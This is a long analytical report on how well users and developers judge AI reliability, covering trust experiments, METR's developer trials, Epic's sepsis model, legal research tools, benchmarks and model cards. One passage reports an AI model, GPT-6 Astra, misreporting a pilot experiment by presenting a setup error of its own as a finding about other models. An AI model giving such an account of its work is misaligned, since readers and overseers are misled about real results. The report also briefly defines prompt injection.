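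False trust also depends on how often the system is right, so the figures above 40% would not apply to a more reliable system. Suppose people with the same acceptance rates as the trace group used a system that is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 answers, they would accept 60 right ones and 11 wrong ones, for a false trust rate of about 15%. They would also reject 20 right answers, so underreliance would be more common than overreliance.

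Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the explanation helpful. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This is another reason not to treat Pew's ratings of chatbot helpfulness as a measure of well-founded confidence.

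Even people who can choose whether to consult AI often accept its wrong answers. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer, let them ask a chatbot, and secretly varied whether the chatbot was right. In the first of three experiments, people scored about 46% without AI, 71% when the chatbot was accurate and 31% when it was wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, those who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their own answers, even after it had misled them.

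### Judging whole tasks

Programmers using an AI tool see many outputs during one job and can test them, so they should have a better idea of what the tool is worth. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in a trial from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects used in the trial. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which programmers could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

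The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a cut of 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have forecast 46 minutes with it and later estimated 48, but the task would have taken 71.

The programmers reported how long each task took, with screen recordings as a check. The same people who logged the slowdown therefore believed that AI had sped them up. No programmer did the same task both with and without AI, so none could see the difference directly. Their forecasts of task length were reasonably good, correlating at about 0.6 with actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they were wrong about whether AI made them longer or shorter.

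This does not prove that they overestimated the tools' reliability. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. A programmer may know that a tool is wrong more than half the time and still underestimate how long it takes to prompt it, read its output and fix the mistakes. Becker and colleagues found evidence that low reliability contributed to the slowdown, along with the size of the projects, the programmers' deep familiarity with them, unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, and over-optimism about AI.

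The trial also comes unusually close to comparing the two sides of a confidence gap. The researchers described the set-up to 54 machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, and asked them to predict the result. On average, these experts expected AI to cut the time by 38%, 14 points more than the programmers had forecast. Thirty-four experts in economics expected 39%. People close to AI development were therefore more optimistic than users about the same tasks, and both groups were wrong about the direction of the effect. The 14-point difference is not a confidence gap as defined here, because the machine-learning experts had not necessarily built the tools and were predicting time saved.

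The slowdown finding itself is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Among the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). Among 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

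METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, and METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026.

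Programmers may still overestimate the gain. In a survey that METR (2026) ran from February to April 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work, depending on the question's wording. The two can differ because people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that nobody really needs. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the 2025 result may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic. METR used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the medians may not represent technical workers in general.

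As of May 2026, METR knew of no study other than the 2025 trial that had compared programmers' beliefs about AI's effect with measurements on the same people and tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone a model. In this pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This result shows how much better the newer model is, but it doesn't show whether users recognize the improvement.

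Users who correctly judge that an AI tool makes them faster may still overestimate its benefit, because they may not notice the extra work it creates for other people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work records at 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised coding productivity, but that software output rose less. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for changes more often.

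### Distrusting AI and accepting its answers

Many people say they distrust AI, yet participants in experiments accept most of what it tells them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, nearly half of respondents distrusted AI output, and 66% complained of answers that were "almost right but not quite" (Dubach, *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*). The people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong advice.

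People who doubt an AI system can be consistent in accepting its answers unchecked. By Brom and Weigang's rule, a person who thinks a system is right 60% of the time should do so whenever a mistake is less than 2.5 times as bad as having to check. People also tend to bring AI the tasks they expect it to handle well, so they can distrust AI in general and still have good reason to trust the answers they ask for.

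The rest comes from a difference between two quantities. A survey asks for a general opinion, which people form from news stories, remembered mistakes and attitudes to technology. An experiment asks about one answer that is in front of them, usually fluent and with no visible sign of error. If both concern the same N answers, they should agree. General confidence U should equal the average of the confidence u the person gives to each answer:

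$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i.$$

A user's overall estimate of a system's reliability can differ from the average confidence they place in its individual answers. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. A user estimates that it is right 60% of the time, but after reading 100 of its answers, gives them an average 85% chance of being correct. The overall estimate is 20 points too low, and the individual ratings are on average 5 points too high. If the developer correctly expects 80%, the confidence gap is 20 points by the first measure and −5 by the second. A developer who saw only the first might try to reassure users who already trust individual answers too much.

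Studies of how people read AI answers suggest why the individual ratings run high. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised participants' confidence. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people who mainly used chatbots were confident even when their accuracy was low. Several called the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". The paper also describes a study in which people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low.

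Users do not always check claims they doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a study in which 77 people answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a language model that researchers had set up to give plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the model most copied whole paragraphs, did not read the task carefully at the start, and accepted false statements despite hesitating over them.

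By contrast, the programmers in METR's first trial were too optimistic about AI in general but rejected more than half of its individual suggestions. General attitudes do somewhat influence individual decisions. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in technology were more likely to follow the chatbot uncritically.

### Paid participants and real users

Most of these experiments used people who had no personal need for the answers. Participants in the trivia experiment were told not to look anything up, and Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants could not solve. Real users can search the web, run the code or ask a colleague, and often know something about the subject. In the false-trust study, participants who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they already knew the answer to the problem, and 47% of the time when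 they said they had no idea how to solve it. There were few such judgements, but the pattern suggests that the experiments underestimate how well users judge answers on subjects they know. The experiments are a better guide to how users judge answers about something unfamiliar, such as an illness they know little about or a foreign tax form.

Real users may also have more at stake than 25 cents. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could consult a model that usually answered the questions wrong. Small payments for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people achieved without AI. A patient deciding whether to take a drug has a much stronger reason to check, and none of these experiments tested stakes of that kind.

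The experiments also differ from everyday use in how often the systems were wrong. The systems tested by Steyvers and by Palod got about half of the questions wrong, or somewhat fewer, because the researchers needed enough errors to study. Participants whose expectations were reasonable for everyday use would therefore look overconfident. Fluency and length are poor guides to whether an answer is right, however rare errors are. So, at least where users cannot check answers, their difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is more likely to carry over to everyday use than the size of their overestimate.

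Real users have one apparent advantage, which is that they can learn from experience. But experience corrects confidence only if people find out when the system was wrong. If users notice a share d of its errors, a system with reliability R will seem to them to be right

$$1-d(1-R)$$

of the time. A system that is right 80% of the time will seem to be right 90% of the time to someone who notices half of its mistakes, however long they use it. METR's programmers worked in their own projects, earned $150 an hour and had every reason to notice whether AI was helping. Even so, the trial moved their estimate of the time saved by only four points, from 24% to 20%.

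## What developers know about reliability, and where outside tests disagree

Developers can learn about a system's errors in a way users can't, by running it on tasks whose right answers they already know. They also see far more use of the system than any one user does, and often work with stronger versions than the public has. But each user knows their own needs better than the developer does, so a developer with excellent evidence about the system in general can still misjudge how it will do on one person's tasks.

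### What each side sees

Before release, a developer runs the system on a test suite, which is a set of tasks with known answers or a marking scheme. If the system is right 80% of the time, a suite of 10,000 tasks will measure that rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. A user who sends 20 requests and grades every answer perfectly has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Out of 1,000 such users, about 69 would see at least 19 right answers and about 32 would see 12 or fewer, so these two groups could reach very different conclusions about the same system.

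After release, the developer also sees aggregate traffic, including what people ask, when they rephrase a request, and when they complain, but this data doesn't include the correct answers. Suppose the system gets 200 of 1,000 requests wrong, users notice half of those errors, and one in ten of those users complains. The developer then receives ten complaints, which would suggest a failure rate of 1% rather than 20%. To find the other 190 errors, somebody has to sample the answers and grade them.

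Staff often use the system more than customers do, and use better versions of it. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An OpenAI researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) advertised access to the company's GPT-6.2 Astra model for $20 a month, so the median researcher's daily use would pay for ten years of that subscription. Staff also try models that the public can't use, so an engineer's impression of "our model" may come from a system that no customer has used.

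Even customers using the same model may get different performance. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads one outside ranking at its maximum setting but only ties with its rivals one setting lower. People on a free plan may have an older or smaller model without knowing it. Developers' staff also know how to word a request, which files to attach and which tasks not to give the system, which raises the success rate they see.

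Users have some evidence that the developer lacks. A nurse knows that a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, and a lawyer knows which clause the client is worried about. These facts can determine whether an answer is useful, but they rarely appear in a test suite.

Outside evaluators usually see less than the developer does. METR recently assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

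### How 95% on a test becomes 70% for one user

Suppose a developer tests a legal chatbot on 2,000 questions, 1,850 about general tenancy law and 150 about the rent rules of particular towns. An adviser at a tenants' charity asks it 500 questions in a year, mostly about town rent rules. How well the chatbot answers each kind of question doesn't depend on who asks.

| Kind of question | Success rate | Developer's test | Adviser's year |
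|---|---|---|---|
| General tenancy law | 98% | 1,813 of 1,850 | 147 of 150 |
| One town's rent rules | 58% | 87 of 150 | 203 of 350 |
| All questions | | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

With two kinds of task, the shortfall is the difference in mix multiplied by the difference in success rates. General questions make up 92.5% of the test and 30% of the adviser's year, so

$$(0.925-0.30)\times(0.98-0.58)=0.25.$$

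The overall test score barely depends on the questions that matter most to the adviser. If the chatbot got every question about town rules wrong, the developer would still measure 91% accuracy, while the adviser would see 29%.

If the developer published the success rate for each kind of question, the adviser could work out the 70% in advance by weighting those rates by their own mix of questions. For this to work, the adviser must be able to recognise the categories, and each category must have enough test questions. With only 150 questions on town rules, the 58% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The example also assumes that the adviser words questions as well as the developer does and uses the same version of the chatbot. Otherwise, the adviser would probably do worse than 70%.

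### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In its documentation, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for separating patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. Guessing would score 0.5.

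Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.

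Much of the difference comes from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, because a later warning is of little use. When they included scores from up to three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then clinicians have often ordered tests and antibiotics, and those orders are in the records the model uses. Epic and the Michigan researchers were therefore measuring performance on different tasks, and the researchers' task was much closer to what hospitals buy the model for.

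Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a weak defence of the reported AUC. Changing the alert threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it can't change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Retraining the model on a hospital's own records could change it. In *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), Ross of the health news outlet STAT later reported that Epic had adopted a more standard definition of sepsis onset and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

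A later study of the original model makes the timing problem look worse. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had started to test for or treat sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. The data came from 2018 to 2020, so neither this result nor the 2021 one applies to the revised model.

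### Legal research tools and the promise of no hallucinations

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and judges have fined lawyers for citing them. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which run the largest legal databases, responded with tools that search a database and then have a model write an answer from the documents found. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters told customers that its tool avoided the problem by relying on the company's trusted content.

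In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested AI legal research tools on more than 200 questions they had written. They registered their plan in advance and graded the answers by hand. The questions included ordinary research requests, questions about one jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and questions with a false premise, such as why a judge dissented in a case in which the judge did not dissent. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%.

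Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but a lawyer who relied only on complete answers would have been misled about twice as often by Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, so about one in five of its complete answers was a hallucination. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions, so more than two in five of its complete answers were hallucinations.

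LexisNexis replied that its promise covered linked citations and was not a promise of perfection. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence that cites it, so the advertised claim could be true of the links even if the answer misled the reader. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on questions like those its customers ask. This is possible, since the researchers included questions meant to expose weaknesses, and a tool can do much better on an easier mix, as the tenancy example shows. But without the questions and grades behind the 90%, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the mix of questions and how much from more lenient grading.

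Thomson Reuters at first did not let the researchers use its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. The company gave them access after that version appeared, and they added the Westlaw result.

These error rates are out of date, since both vendors have replaced the underlying models and added new products. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three other legal tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on about 200 research questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. This suggests that by then a tool could be wrong about a fifth of the time and still match the lawyers checking it. The test did not cover LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, whose claims started the dispute, so it provides little evidence about their products.

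### Two models level on an index and 17 points apart at work

Outside tests also disagree with one another, which makes it harder to judge a developer by any one of them. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard for employees. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and no model met the standard on any task.

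An October version of the test had the opposite pattern. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks once each, including designing graphics, analysing data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and about the same context as a new employee, but no human help. The earlier models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although their index scores were 166 and 169.

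With only 11 tasks, one or two results can change the average a lot. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. The November difference is therefore about the smallest that a test of this size could reliably detect, and it is weak evidence that Fable 5.2 would do better on another employer's work.

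The 65% is the share of items on the marking scheme that the output satisfied, and a human who submitted such work would have to revise it (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It doesn't measure the share of tasks done correctly. If a task has ten independent items and a model satisfies each with probability p, the chance of satisfying all ten is p¹⁰, which is 1.3% at 65% and 14% at 82%. Real items aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can satisfy most of a marking scheme and still finish almost no tasks to standard.

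In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A reader who saw only the write-up could have mistaken the setup error for a real result.

OpenAI had praised the model's judgement on the most demanding professional work in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and told users they could delegate to it with more confidence. Epoch AI's result doesn't flatly contradict this, because GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. Much of what developers claim at launch is comparative, and a model can be the best available without being good enough to use unchecked, so users can't tell from a ranking whether they need to check its work.

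Other outside tests would support different conclusions. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but rated it poor at software engineering. The index's overall score has obscured the same weakness before. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split the index by subject and found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. A programmer choosing between the two by overall score would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

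Stricter scoring produces much lower numbers. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. The 15.8% figure isn't directly comparable with the 65% figure, because it measures finished projects rather than items on a marking scheme, and the models and tasks differ too.

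### OpenAI's success rates on its own staff's tasks

Developers sometimes publish unflattering figures about their own systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete tasks from its researchers without human help. From 1 August to 18 October, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for customers. Both rates are for one company's agents with expert users, so much of the difference comes from the tasks.

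Success also depended on the length of the task. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not be due to better agents alone.

The success rates for the two types of work show how large that effect could be. If staff gave agents one monitoring task for every four serving tasks, the overall success rate would be 36%. If they learned to hand over three monitoring tasks for every two serving tasks, it would be 57%. That 21-point rise is nearly as large as the one OpenAI measured for two-to-four-hour tasks, even though the agents wouldn't have improved. Better agents probably explain some of the increase OpenAI measured, but its figures can't show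 how much.

Someone who sees these numbers in the news may also misread the failures. The summary above Udinmwen's (2026) TechRadar article, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, states that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. OpenAI measured completion without intervention, so an agent that needed a single correction from a researcher would count among the 75%, even if the researcher was delighted with the result.

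OpenAI's staff value the agents highly. Asked a hypothetical question, the median respondent of 101 would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents, according to The Rundown AI. But interviewees also criticised the agents' judgement in research and complained of "AI slop". Staff can find the agents valuable and still criticise their work, just as Anthropic's staff used Claude for most of their work in 2025 but fully delegated little of it.

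### Whether developers are systematically overconfident

The Epic and legal cases make it plausible that developers' headline figures tend to overstate reliability on users' tasks. But these cases are poor evidence that developers in general believe those figures, or that the average developer is overconfident, because researchers didn't choose them at random and have little reason to spend months checking a modest claim about an obscure product.

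Suppose 100 developers each have one product. Twenty overstate its reliability by 15 points, twenty understate it by 15 and sixty are exactly right, so the average error is zero. Outsiders test ten of the overstated claims because they look suspicious, but only one of the understated claims and four of the accurate ones. In the published record, two-thirds of the developers are overconfident and the average error is an overstatement of 9 points.

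The choice of tasks can have the same effect within a single test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to track what AI still can't do, but readers who learn that no model met the standard on any task should also know that the test excluded one a model would most likely have passed.

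Outside tests can also be wrong. Epoch AI audited its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its main tiers, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores rose after the corrections, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. Anyone who used the old scores to accuse a developer of exaggerating was relying partly on faulty questions.

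There are still reasons to expect even honest developers to overestimate their systems' reliability. Suppose a developer has five equally good versions of a system, tests each on a suite whose scores have a random error of 2 points, and releases the version with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 2.3 points too high, because the developer has picked the version whose random error was most favorable. This is much smaller than the 25-point drop the tenants' adviser showed on a different mix of tasks. Developers also choose which results to advertise. Mowshowitz says the charts at the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra were somewhat selected, as such charts always are, but that OpenAI published the rest for anyone who clicked through.

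Advertising is also a poor guide to what a company's staff believe. OpenAI praised GPT-6 Astra's judgement in its announcement, while its own researchers complained about the judgement of the company's agents. Developers look overconfident if we judge them by their marketing. There is very little evidence either way about what the engineers who read failure logs every day expect, and what exists (OpenAI's 25%, for instance) suggests they don't think their system is nearly always right.

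A fair test would give the makers of a random sample of AI products the developers' half of the matched survey described earlier, and would publish every comparison between their answers and the test results, including those where the developer was right. Regular tests such as Epoch AI's avoid part of the selection problem because they cover the leading models whether or not anyone disputes their makers' claims. But they don't record developers' predictions beforehand, so they show how well a model works but not whether its developer expected it to work better.

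## Whether model cards and system cards reach users

Developers publish some of what they know about reliability in model cards and system cards. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and a system card does the same for a product, though many people use the terms interchangeably. The adviser at the tenants' charity could have learned from a good card to expect 70% instead of 95%. But most cards focus on other things, and probably few users open them. There is better evidence that cards reach specialists.

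### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every model with a one- to two-page record. The record would have nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on intended use would name uses to avoid, such as running the model on texts too short for it.

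The main demand in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was that developers break test results down by groups of people and by conditions of use. Commercial face recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and an overall score hides that kind of failure.

A breakdown by kind of task would help in the same way. Suppose the tenants' adviser knows that the chatbot is right on 98% of general questions and 58% of questions about one town's rent rules, and gives each answer the rate for its kind. Of the 350 right answers in the adviser's year, 147 (42%) get the higher rating, compared with 3 of the 150 wrong ones (2%). By the formula for two-level ratings,

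$$\mathrm{AUC}=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0.42-0.02)=0.70.$$

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read a model's answers and default explanations reached an AUC of about 0.59. The adviser would do better without reading any answers, but with only the overall figure, the adviser's AUC would be 0.5.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, proposes model cards for people who build with models, buy them, regulate them or are affected by their decisions. It does not list people who type questions into a finished product as a separate group of readers.

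System cards have since become much longer and serve a different purpose. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a current example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews it under headings such as biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards, malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection, and ends with the model's welfare. The card for the previous version had more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Much of such a card shows that the company looked for catastrophic risks before release. The public has good reason to want that evidence, but an accountant can't use it to find out how often the model misreads an invoice.

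Some of the contents would help an ordinary user. Anyone who lets a model manage their inbox should want to know how often prompt injection works, meaning how often a model obeys instructions hidden in a web page or email it reads. Cards in this series also report capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best at "high" effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. A user could learn from this that the maximum setting isn't always best.

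The main information this user lacks is a success rate for a recognisable kind of task, with a definition of success. Statements about improvement are a poor substitute. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over the previous Sonnet model. A fall from 30% to 15% or from 4% to 2% would fit that description, but a user would need to check the answers much more often in the first case.

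Even a precise score can mislead if some of the test questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a fifth of them were, and the model gets all of those right, along with 75% of the rest. It scores 80% but will get only 75% of new questions right. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

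### Five things that have to happen

A card changes a user's confidence only if the developer publishes the information and the user sees it, understands it, finds it relevant to their task and acts on it. The share of users it influences is therefore a product,

$$p=p_{\text{published}}\times p_{\text{seen}}\times p_{\text{understood}}\times p_{\text{relevant}}\times p_{\text{acted on}},$$

where each factor is the share of people who pass that step among those who passed the earlier ones.

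Suppose a company publishes everything and one user in 50 opens the card. If half of those users understand it, a third of those who understand it find something about their own task, and half of those change how much they check, the card influences one user in 600. Rewriting it so that every reader understands it would only double the number of users influenced. Showing it to every user could multiply that number by up to 50, but the increase would probably be smaller because the new readers would be less diligent than the old ones.

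These numbers are invented to illustrate why evidence about one step isn't enough. Most research on documentation is about publication, the easiest step to observe from outside.

### What developers publish

Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models for others to download. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022, of which 32,111 had a model card. Keyword searches found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. So only about 7% of all the models had a section on their limitations.

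Popular models had better documentation. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, and among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section. Of those sections, 89% included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production, and a section can contain little else. Among all cards, only about 4% had an evaluation section that gave results, which is 26.9% of the evaluation sections.

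The keyword method may have missed some sections because developers use so many different headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in a later sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, with information about usage under 97 of them. This variety also makes it harder to compare models.

The best-known measure for large companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and impact. They had asked 23 companies to submit reports on their practices. For six of the 13 they scored, including Anthropic, they gathered the information themselves.

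The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Writer and AI21 Labs had the next-highest scores after IBM. Most of the best-known companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time, which received 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

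Some of the decline was real. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and that the company published no technical report for Llama 4.

Companies that mainly sell to other businesses scored much higher than the rest. This may be because customers such as banks and hospitals, unlike individual subscribers, can demand documents before signing a contract. But the index included only four such companies, and Stanford CRFM reports that their lead was especially large on the resources behind a model, such as training data and computing power, where they averaged about five times as many points as the others. Information about those resources can settle a buyer's worries about copyright, but it doesn't show how often the model is right.

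Companies also earn points on the index for disclosing their water use and organisational chart, so a high score doesn't mean that users can find out about reliability. A different checklist can reverse a company's ranking. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on the completeness of public documentation for 50 models, and gave nearly half the weight to safety tests and severe risks. xAI scored about 80%, among the highest of the developers, in the same year that the index gave it 14 out of 100.

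Hallucination is the item on that checklist closest to reliability as users experience it. It was worth four points per model, or 200 across the 50 models, and the models lost 124 of those points. The language models that did the scoring checked only whether information was present and detailed, so a developer could earn full marks by publishing a detailed but misleading test.

### Short cards, impact cards and labels

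Little direct evidence exists on how many chatbot users open a system card. A 200-page card takes nearly seven hours to read at two minutes a page. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long commentary on those models' system card from June 2026, skims the parts that had changed little since earlier cards, and its readers are enthusiasts.

Hugging Face displays a model's card on the page where people download the model. Liang and colleagues tested whether adding a detailed card increased downloads. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had no card or only a sparse one. Weekly downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about as much as in that batch's control group. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, while those of its control group didn't change significantly.

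The difference between the batches may be due to chance, because each had so few models. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing, because the second batch went up only a week later and its three-week follow-up also included Thanksgiving.

Downloads don't measure how well users judge a model. If a card convinces people that a model is unsuitable for their task, downloads should fall even though the card has worked as intended. A flattering card could raise downloads and leave its readers worse informed.

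*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found a long model card harder to understand than a short one. The short card also made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Trust ratings can't show whether that was an improvement, because that depends on how trustworthy the AI was.

Bogucka and colleagues designed a card that describes a system's risks, benefits, data and accuracy in plain terms. In a study of 235 people in the United States, they compared the card with a longer report that had similar content. The study used two hypothetical systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads licence plates. Each participant read the card for one system and the report for the other, and after each wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the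 researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

| Group | Email rating, card | Email rating, report | Time, card | Time, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s |
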